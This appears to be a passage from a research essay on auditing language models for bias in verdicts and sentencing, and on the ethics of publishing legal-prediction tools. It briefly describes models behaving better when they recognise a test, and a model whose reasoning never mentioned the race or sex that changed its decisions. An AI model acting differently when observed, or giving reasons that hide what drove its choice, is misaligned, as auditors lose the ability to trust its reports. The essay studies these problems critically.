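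Lukk (2026) got a different result in *FairFund-Bench* by asking 14 models to divide $10,000 among people who needed help with rent, medical bills or education. The gap between racial groups was $36 when the requests were identical except for the names, and $121 when the test was disguised. Vohra and Ravikiran reran Lukk's other tasks, rating and ranking the requests, on newer models. Their results pointed in the same direction but were too uncertain to confirm Lukk's. Models can clearly recognise obvious tests, but it is less certain how much bias this hides.

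A verdict test usually shows the model one defendant at a time, which makes it harder to recognise as a test than four identical applications side by side. But a trial in which the only evidence is a tweet about a bad dream doesn't look much like real work, so the model may still recognise it as a test. If a model does behave better when it recognises a test, the results may understate its bias in real work, whether they are good or bad.

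### Why results point in opposite directions

Experiments on models disagree about which groups they favour:

| Experiment | How the model learned the group | What it decided | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues | The prompt stated it | Yes or no for one person | Black people and women |
| Hofmann and colleagues | Dialect | Conviction or a death sentence | Speakers of standard English |
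| Karvonen and Marks | Names or colleges | Whether to interview someone | Black people and women |
| Keita and colleagues | Names, pronouns and descriptions | Salary | Men |
| Rozado | A stated sex and names | Which of two people gets something good | Women |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Names | Jobs, loans and emergency care | No reliable difference |

The first two rows come from different models, tasks and clues, so they may not contradict each other about Black people. Törnberg suggests that training overcorrects obvious discrimination but leaves the dialect penalty alone, which may partly explain the difference. Dialect is an indirect clue to race, but that alone doesn't explain the difference, because Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured applicants linked to historically Black colleges, which are also an indirect clue. It seems more likely that the models count the dialect itself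 against the speaker.

Both effects could act on the same defendant. Suppose stating that a defendant is Black adds 0.4 to the log-odds of acquittal, and speaking AAE subtracts 0.6. A Black defendant who speaks standard English gains 0.4, while one who speaks AAE loses 0.2. If half of the Black defendants speak AAE, the average effect is a gain of 0.1. An auditor who looked only at that average would report a slight preference for Black defendants and miss that half of them are worse off.

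The format of the question also affects how much bias a test finds. Rozado summarises an earlier study of hiring in which models preferred women when they compared two résumés, but rated men and women almost equally when they saw one résumé at a time. A likely reason is that ratings are coarse. A model may give a man and a woman 8 out of 10 each, but if it has to choose between them, a very slight preference can decide the choice. Kondapally and colleagues likewise found that dialect gaps mostly grew when models compared two tweets.

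Lukk found that models favoured minorities when rating requests for money one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking the requests together. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and emergency care and didn't find it, so it may depend on the test materials. For courts, the safest approach is to match the test's format to the decision, so a test of criminal verdicts would present one defendant at a time, and a test of custody disputes would ask the model to choose between two parents.

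The result can also depend on whether being chosen is good or bad. The models Rozado tested chose women more often for good outcomes, such as promotions and loans, but the preference disappeared for bad ones, such as being the suspect who is arrested or the accomplice who gets a harsher sentence. Across all the bad outcomes, the models picked the man 51.3% of the time, and the only clear gap was in who they blamed for a relationship conflict. Someone who had seen only the promotion and loan results might have wrongly predicted that the models would sentence men more harshly.

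The opposite results on salaries and hiring are harder to explain because the studies used different models and materials. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) suggests that the direction of gender bias may depend on the task and the wording of the job description. It cites a study in which job advertisements in male-dominated fields emphasised leadership and technical skill, and ChatGPT reproduced that pattern when it assessed candidates.

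### From a short prompt to a court file

The dialect experiment based verdicts on a single tweet, but courts consider real evidence, which might overwhelm a model's small leaning towards conviction. Suppose a defendant's dialect adds 0.5 to the log-odds of conviction. If the model would otherwise convict with a probability of 50%, this raises it to 62%. If strong evidence has already made the probability 99%, the same leaning raises it only to 99.4%.

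On this view, a trial with no evidence magnifies a model's leaning. That makes the leaning easy to see, but the size of the gap doesn't predict how large it would be in real trials. The leaning would still matter in close cases, where a defendant most needs a fair judge.

The calculation assumes that the leaning stays the same as the file gets longer, which may be wrong. Karvonen and Marks found that extra detail can bring out a bias that simple tests miss. They had models screen résumés and told them not to discriminate. The gaps were small with a simple prompt, but when they added a company's name, location and description of its culture, the gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

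Asking these three models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in that test because the newer model rejected almost everyone. The researchers also examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's race or sex, and its reasoning never mentioned either. A judge who read a model's reasons for a biased draft might therefore find nothing wrong with them.

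*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared abstract tests of bias with realistic tasks. Seven models took three abstract tests, such as working out whether "she" refers to the physician or the secretary in a sentence, and did three kinds of writing, including bedtime stories about children who grow up to do various jobs. Choosing the model with the least gender bias on the abstract tests was no better than choosing at random for finding the model whose writing was least biased.

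Results on one writing task didn't predict results on another very well either. So a realistic test may be informative only about the task it imitates, and a model that writes fair bedtime stories might not write fair judgments. But seven models are too few to rule out a modest connection.

Not all of the more recent results suggest that realistic tests reveal hidden bias. Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised tests found no reliable racial gap, and the pain-management audit found no racial or sex gap in short answers about invented patients. That audit recommends testing dialect, notes of realistic length and free-text answers next, because the short format may be preventing a disparity from appearing.

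There seems to be no published check of this kind for verdicts. Researchers could measure ten models' bias on one-paragraph trials and again on complete case files, and see whether the same models were the most biased on both. Hu and colleagues' Chinese cases are closer to real files than a tweet is, but a judge had already selected their facts. Tamkin and colleagues consider real decisions the best evidence, but note that studying them is expensive and raises privacy and ethical problems. Until someone compares results from short trials and full case files, a short verdict test can identify a bias worth investigating, but it can't predict how many real defendants the bias would affect.

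### What failing and passing are worth

A failed test is a reason against using a model in court, while a passed test doesn't justify using it. This is partly because short tests miss things. Imagine 1,000 models, half of which would be biased in real cases. Suppose a short test catches 60% of the biased models and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

| | Fail the test | Pass the test |
|---|---|---|
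| Biased in real cases | 300 | 200 |
| Not biased in real cases | 25 | 475 |

In this invented example, 92% of the 325 models that fail are biased, but so are 30% of the 675 that pass. Failure is strong evidence of bias here because unbiased models rarely fail. If a researcher mistakenly gives Black names to weaker applications, unbiased models will fail too, and failure will be much weaker evidence of bias.

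Small biases are especially easy to miss. Suppose a model changes one verdict in 1,000 to the disadvantage of some group. A researcher who tests 300 pairs has a 74% chance of seeing no change, but a court that used the model for 100,000 defendants from that group would give about 100 of them a worse verdict because of the bias. Anyone who reports that a model passed a test should therefore report the smallest bias the test could have detected. Vohra and Ravikiran checked what their test could detect by adding artificial gaps to their data. They measured a gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but they couldn't reliably detect gaps of 0.05 or 0.10.

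Better tests would make a pass more informative about bias, but a pass still wouldn't show that the model is fit to judge. A model that sentenced every defendant to two years in prison would have no inconsistency and no bias, like the model that gave everyone forty years for the bicycle. It would even pass Hu and colleagues' test for imbalanced inaccuracy, because its error would be the same for both versions of a case. That result would be correct, since the model would treat both versions alike, but the model would still be unfit to judge because it would give a shoplifter the same sentence as a murderer.

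A model that gives every defendant the same sentence could still hurt one group more than another. If most of the women before the court have committed minor thefts and most of the men robberies, a fixed sentence of two years will be too harsh for many of the women and too lenient for many of the men. Counterfactual pairs can't reveal this, because they compare a female thief with a male thief and never with a male robber.

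Failing the test doesn't always rule out a model. Imagine a second model that gives suitable sentences for every offence, except that it adds a week if the defendant is a man. It fails the test and the two-year model passes, but almost anyone would prefer to be sentenced by the second model. The extra week is unjust, and a court should refuse the model until the developer removes it, unless the alternative is a judge who adds a month for the same reason. The second model might be worth considering after that fix, but the two-year model would be unacceptable whatever its results on counterfactual pairs.

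## How researchers test models on verdicts without recommending their use

Before ChatGPT existed, researchers were already arguing about whether anyone should publish this kind of work. The argument started with a program for predicting prison terms. For *Charge-Based Prison Term Prediction with Deep Gating Network* (2019), Chen, Cai and colleagues collected 238,749 criminal cases from a website run by China's Supreme People's Court and trained a neural network on most of them. Four of the five researchers worked for Gridsum, a company in Beijing. The network used the prosecutors' accusation to predict a term of between 1 and 240 months for each charge.

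To get a total for someone facing several charges, Chen and colleagues used a simple rule in place of the more complicated ones in Chinese law:

$$\text{total} = \min\left(240,\ \frac{\text{longest term} + \text{sum of all terms}}{2}\right)$$

In one of their cases, a man called Cui got into a conflict in a bar and then bit a police officer at the station. The court gave him 12 months for creating disturbances and 12 for obstructing public affairs. If the network had predicted both terms correctly, the rule would have given a total of (12 + 24)/2, or 18 months.

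The network predicted the exact prison term for a charge 9% of the time and came within 20% of it 43% of the time. If the 43% rate held for five-year terms, more than half of its predictions would be under four years or over six.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless recommended that courts use the program. They proposed the "Review Phase", in which other judges check the presiding judge's decision and the program could act as one more anonymous checker. They warned that it might have learned past discrimination and that judges might rely on it too much, but they didn't measure any bias.

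### The objection to publishing it

The next year, in *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death*, Leins, Lau and Baldwin (2020) asked whether a leading conference should have published the paper, and who should make such decisions. Some of their objections concerned the data. The paper mentioned no ethical review and no contact with courts or defendants. Its dataset left out first names but kept surnames and places, which could identify someone from an ethnic minority or a thinly populated area. The dataset could also preserve a conviction that a court later overturned.

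Their larger objection was to the program's purpose. Researchers call a system "dual use" when it was built for one purpose but could be used for another, harmful one. OpenAI, for example, at first released only a small version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write propaganda. But a prison-term predictor can do harm even when people use it as intended, so Leins and colleagues worried mainly about its "primary use". A court that followed the recommendation exactly would still have to decide how much weight to give the program, and could pass on whatever bias the program had learned. They suggested that algorithms perhaps shouldn't inform decisions about a person's freedom at all.

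Leins and colleagues didn't say that the conference should have rejected the paper. The conference's rules at the time gave reviewers no ethical standard to apply, although the following year the organisers reserved the right to reject papers on ethical grounds. Leins and colleagues also doubted that a professional association should act as the field's ethical gatekeeper. They favoured requiring researchers to document each new dataset, and considered requiring a risk assessment for code and models too.

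### Academic freedom and the burden of proof

In *On the Ethical Limits of Natural Language Processing on Legal Text*, Tsarapatsanis and Aletras (2021) defend the decision to publish. They had a stake in the question, having earlier helped to build a program that predicted decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. They define academic freedom as scholars' freedom to choose their topics and standards without undue outside pressure. It doesn't automatically outweigh privacy or the risk of harm, but they think it creates a presumption in favour of research, so that anyone who wants to stop a project has to show that the risk is "clear, present and significant".

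They give two arguments for this presumption. If academic freedom protects the researcher's dignity, a merely possible bad consequence isn't enough to override it, just as a government shouldn't ban a painting because it may offend some people. If academic freedom is instead valuable for its results, free inquiry makes people more likely to find the truth, and a speculative harm is too small to outweigh that benefit.

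The researchers point out that countries disagree about how far to protect the privacy of people named in public court records. Trials are public partly so that people can check how the state uses its power. The researchers also thought the dataset was very unlikely to hurt any defendant, since a supreme court's decisions are final and rarely reopened.

That last point rests on a mistake, which Leins and colleagues also made. The Supreme People's Court runs the website, but the site publishes judgments from courts at every level, and lower courts try offences such as biting a police officer. Many of these defendants could have appealed, so the dataset is more likely to include overturned convictions than either side assumed.

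The main disagreement was whether courts would use such a program. Tsarapatsanis and Aletras called the chance of an unacceptable use small, perhaps "almost completely theoretical", and said their opponents had given no evidence that the Chinese authorities were planning one. They acknowledged that they weren't experts on China and might be wrong.

### Whether courts were likely to use it

They were wrong about advice to judges. Chinese courts now use language models to review files and draft judgments. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* also mentions that models help judges by checking verdicts for consistency, which is close to what Chen and colleagues recommended.

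Tsarapatsanis and Aletras were right that courts wouldn't soon hand sentencing over to a program. China's rules still require a human decision. They seem to have had full automation in mind, because they wrote that the use people feared would need "a radical reform of the judicial system". But Chen and colleagues had proposed an extra check on the judge, which needs no such reform. This kind of use already existed in 2021, when American courts had been consulting risk scores at sentencing for years.

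In their 2022 paper on predicting failed claims, Valvoda and colleagues went further and wrote that similar models were already in use for sentencing in China. But the work they cite introduced a dataset for predicting judgments, which is weak evidence that any court was using such models.

Publishing the 2019 paper may not have changed anything. No court is known to have used its network, and the newer Chinese systems rely on a different technology. If courts were going to adopt AI anyway, rejecting the paper would have suppressed some knowledge without protecting anyone. So Tsarapatsanis and Aletras could be right that the conference should have published it, even though they underestimated how soon courts would use AI.

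Academic freedom protects research into whether a network can predict prison terms, but it is a much weaker defence for recommending that courts use the network. That recommendation is a proposal about how to run a court, and critics can reject it without restricting anyone's research.

Putting the whole burden of proof on objectors is also impractical because they often can't get the evidence. Gridsum knew far more about its possible customers than three academics in Melbourne did. Tsarapatsanis and Aletras have good reason not to require researchers to prove that their work is harmless, since almost nobody could. But researchers can at least state what a study is for and what its results wouldn't justify, and they can do this without giving up publication.

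### What counts as dual use

Researchers disagree on what "dual use" covers. Van Miltenburg (2025), in *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation*, uses the term for any unintended harm that research causes people. Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023), in *Thorny Roses*, limit it to the malicious reuse of something developed without harmful intent. They exclude tasks whose main use is already harmful and give predicting reoffending as an example.

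The narrow definition doesn't cover the most likely way for a bias test to cause harm, which is that a court buys a model because it did well on a published test. The court isn't acting maliciously and may want to treat people equally. The broad definition includes this case, but it also includes so much that some researchers find it useless. When van Miltenburg surveyed members of a research group on text generation, one of the 23 respondents called the question ridiculous and said it could equally apply to a hammer or a kitchen sink.

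A more useful question is how much a court would have to add to a study before it could decide a real case with it. A court could have tried the 2019 method by training a similar network on the published data and giving it new accusations, but it would have to add all the evidence to use the dialect experiment.

Concern about misuse doesn't always change what researchers do. Of the 48 people who completed the survey by Kaffee and colleagues, 77% thought dual use was somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. In almost a third of the answers about preventing misuse, respondents said they took no steps.

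### What later researchers say their tests are for

Hofmann and colleagues simulated the use of AI to predict verdicts and death sentences, which they call "an application of AI that we do *not* support". They also describe AI decisions about jobs and crimes as "inherently problematic". They ran the experiment because other people were developing systems for these purposes.

Their design is consistent with this. The only evidence was an unrelated tweet, so no verdict could be correct, and the researchers didn't try to measure accuracy. A court clerk could in principle paste a real defendant's statement into their published code, but the resulting verdict would be based on no evidence, and an ordinary chatbot would be more useful.

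Tamkin and colleagues write that a good result on their test isn't "sufficient grounds" for using a model in high-risk decisions, and that adding a human reviewer isn't a sufficient safeguard. They also say that governments and societies should influence whether models are used for such decisions, instead of leaving that choice to individual companies.

Unlike university researchers, Anthropic also sets the terms on which customers use Claude. Its researchers write in the abstract that they "do not endorse or permit" automated decisions in the high-risk cases they study. In the same sentence, they present their instructions for reducing bias as "pathways toward safer deployment in use cases where they may be appropriate".

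The two parts of that sentence are compatible, because the 70 questions range from parole to shop refunds, and a person can oppose AI decisions about parole while accepting them for refunds. But the researchers averaged the effect of their instructions over all the questions and published the wording. A parole board that ignored Anthropic's terms could copy those instructions as easily as a shop could.

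Hu and colleagues state that their methods, results and toolkit are only for evaluating and auditing models, and "should not replace any human decision-making in real-world legal systems". But their test resembles real use, because the models read altered real cases and gave a charge, a verdict and a sentence, as a court would want an AI judge to do. The sentences they gave were too inaccurate to use, but the same test could be run on a more accurate model.

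The abstract of the conference version makes the purpose less clear. It says that "when LLMs [large language models] act as judges", they must be able to resolve judicial issues fairly if people are to trust them. Someone who read only this sentence might think that Hu and colleagues were helping to prepare models to serve as judges.

Several other researchers describe fairness as a condition for using models. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* calls fairness, reliability and safety "a prerequisite for real-world adoption", and Xie and colleagues say that bringing models into judicial decisions requires rigorous safety tests. Meeting these conditions is not enough to justify using a model.

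*Evaluation Ethics of LLMs in Legal Domain* (2024) comes closer to treating fairness as enough reason to use a model. GPT-4's convictions did not differ between men and women, but the length of its sentences depended heavily on the defendant's sex. The researchers conclude that GPT-4 "could become more viable" if it overcame this bias. They also treat bias as a sign that a model has a weak grasp of the law, which suggests that better legal knowledge would remove it. But a judge who knows the law perfectly can still give men longer sentences than women within the range the law allows.

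The gap between what researchers advise and what they produce is widest in the 2022 paper by Valvoda and colleagues. They warn against using their own models to automate courts, but they also built a better predictor of court decisions and published its code.

The researchers have a reasonable defence for testing models on verdicts without recommending their use. They found that models did badly at predicting failed claims, which gives courts a reason to be careful. Their predictor also needs the court's written account of the facts, which doesn't exist until somebody has judged the case.

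Leakage makes many prediction studies unreliable, and it also makes their programs hard to use in court. Researchers who take the good advice to use only documents from before the decision will get more trustworthy results, but they will also build predictors that courts could more easily use. Chen and colleagues, for example, avoided much of the leakage by using the prosecutors' accusation, which brought their program closer to something a court could install.

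### Four designs compared

| | Chen and colleagues | Hofmann and colleagues | Tamkin and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose cases | Real defendants | Invented defendants with real tweets | Invented people | Real cases with altered details |
| What they measured | Accuracy | Difference between dialects | Difference between groups | Differences and accuracy |
| What they released | Data for training a predictor | Code for the test | Questions and prompts | A testing toolkit |
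| Fixes offered | None for bias | None; larger models and feedback training didn't solve the problem | Instructions that reduce bias | None tested |
| What a good score permits | They recommend use as a check on judges | No court use, which they oppose | Not enough for high-risk use | Auditing only, not replacing human decisions |

The most important choice is whether to measure a model's accuracy or the difference in how it treats two defendants. Measuring how closely a model matches real court sentences helps a court decide whether the model could do the sentencing. A study of the difference between defendants can use a case that nobody could decide properly.

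Publishing code and prompts adds little to what people can already do, since anyone can ask a chatbot to sentence a thief. A large set of real cases with their sentences adds much more, because a developer can train a model on it.

Invented defendants also avoid the privacy problem in the 2019 dataset. Hu and colleagues say they took care to protect personal information, but if a reader could still recognise the defendant in an altered judgment, the altered file might link a real person to a false religion or level of wealth.

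### Whether to publish a fix

A researcher who finds a bias often wants to help remove it, but a fix can also remove a court's reason for not using the model. Suppose that *N* people face decisions by a model, that bias makes a share *b* of them worse off, and that a further share *c* are worse off for other reasons than they would have been with a human judge. The number harmed is then

$$H = N(b + c)$$

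If *b* is 5% and *c* is 3%, the model harms 80 of every 1,000 people it judges. Suppose a published fix reduces *b* to 1%, which lowers the total to 40. If the fix also leads more courts to adopt the model, so that it judges 3,000 people instead of 1,000, the model harms 120. In this example, the fix increases the number of people harmed if it more than doubles the model's use.

The answer changes if the model is otherwise better than the judges it replaces. Suppose that *c* is −3%, because the model corrects more mistakes than it adds. Before the fix, 20 more people per 1,000 are worse off than better off. The fix reverses that difference, so wider use becomes a benefit. Researchers can therefore measure a bias without deciding whether courts should use the model, but they can't fully judge the effects of publishing a fix without deciding that too.

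There is a strong argument for publishing the fix anyway. If courts are going to use models whatever researchers say, then publishing does not change *N*, and any reduction in *b* helps. Tamkin and colleagues similarly say that reducing these risks early is important because some high-stakes uses have already begun. Keeping a known fix secret so that courts stay wary would also use defendants as a means of pressure, since those already facing the biased model would be left exposed to its bias in order to protect others.

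This argument needs evidence that courts will use AI, and that evidence should come from someone other than the companies selling it. Assuming that courts will adopt AI can also make adoption more likely. If every researcher makes that assumption and works only on making AI acceptable, courts will hear less from people who think they shouldn't adopt it.

If a developer reduces the bias in a general model through training, everyone who uses the model benefits, and so does a defendant whose judge secretly consults it. This fix doesn't require anyone to tell courts how to set up an AI judge. An instruction written for parole decisions helps only if someone sets up a system for those decisions and remembers to include the instruction. Developers who know about a bias have a duty to correct it in the model, because people will use the model in ways the developers forbid. University researchers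 usually can't retrain a company's model, but they can report the bias and test whether the company's correction worked.

### Real sentences as the standard

A test that compares a model's sentences with those of real courts treats the courts' sentences as correct, even if the researchers don't believe they are. Hu and colleagues call the gap between the models' sentences and real ones "far from satisfactory". But if they are right that more accurate models tend to be more biased, a model that matches the courts more closely could be less fair.

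Researchers needed sentences from real court cases to check whether a model's predictions were worse for some groups than for others, but the comparison also ranks models by accuracy. A company could advertise a high rank without mentioning bias, or present a small average error as evidence that its model judges well.

Researchers can limit this by calling the result "distance from past sentences" instead of accuracy. They can also publish the difference in error between groups without ranking the models by total error. This would hide information other researchers might want, such as whether a model is so inaccurate that its apparent lack of bias means little. One compromise is to give the full figures to researchers who ask and leave the ranking out of the abstract and toolkit.

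### When a test becomes a certificate

The free toolkit from Xue and colleagues, which runs the tests in *LLMs on Trial*, helps auditors who can't program. It also lets a vendor produce an official-looking report that its model showed no significant bias. None of the rules for courts in China, India, Quebec or the EU specifies a test, so a vendor could choose one that its model passes.

Companies can also pass by persistence. Suppose that a mildly biased model has a 20% chance of passing a test by luck, and that the company makes ten slightly different versions of it. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

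$$1 - 0.8^{10} = 0.89$$

The company can sell that version without mentioning the other nine. It could also train the model on the public test cases until the model gave both members of each pair the same sentence, but the model might still treat men and women differently in a new case.

Researchers in the field already recognise this danger. In the survey by Kaffee and colleagues, respondents who worked on ethics rated their own area 4.1 out of 5 for vulnerability to misuse, the second-highest score among the eleven areas listed. One of the harms they named was "ethics washing", or using ethics research to make a product look more responsible than it is. The scores come from few people, so the exact ranking is unreliable.

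Keeping toolkits private would be a poor solution because only companies and the researchers they trusted could test the models, and a defendant's lawyer would have to accept the company's word. A better solution would be to publish the method and some of the cases while an independent auditor keeps the rest secret and replaces them regularly. The auditor should publish every result, including the failures.

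A warning in a research paper doesn't protect people who see only the vendor's report. Hu and colleagues put their statement about not replacing human decisions after the paper's conclusion, where few buyers of court software will find it. The toolkit could print the same statement next to every score, along with the number of earlier attempts. A dishonest company could delete the statement, but a court that knew the standard format would notice it was missing.

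### Designing a test that is little use to a court

A researcher can make a test hard to turn into an AI judge by leaving out something a real decision needs. The dialect experiment leaves out the evidence, but this also makes it a poor guide to how models decide cases with strong evidence.

A more realistic version could give the model a long case file with witness statements and a criminal record, but leave out the one fact that would settle the case. In a bicycle theft, for example, the file might not show whether the owner had lent the bicycle to the defendant. The researcher would change only the defendant's sex or dialect and publish the average gap between verdicts, not the individual verdicts. This would test the model on a realistic amount of material without showing courts whether the model could decide a complete case.

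For sentencing, a researcher could invent a country and its criminal law. The law might punish theft with two to eight months in prison and list the only facts that may affect the term. A ten-month sentence would be a legal error, and a consistent gap between men's and women's sentences within the permitted range would be bias. The researcher could check for both without treating any real court's sentences as correct. Training a model to do well on this test would teach it law that no real court applies.

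Models might recognise the invented country as part of a test and behave unusually well. They may also have learned biases about particular real offences that wouldn't appear under invented law. A researcher could check for these problems by testing the models on a few real case files, with permission and without publishing them, to see whether the gaps go in the same direction as in the invented cases. If they don't, the researcher will need more real cases to measure the bias properly, which will also make the study more useful to anyone who wants to build an AI judge.
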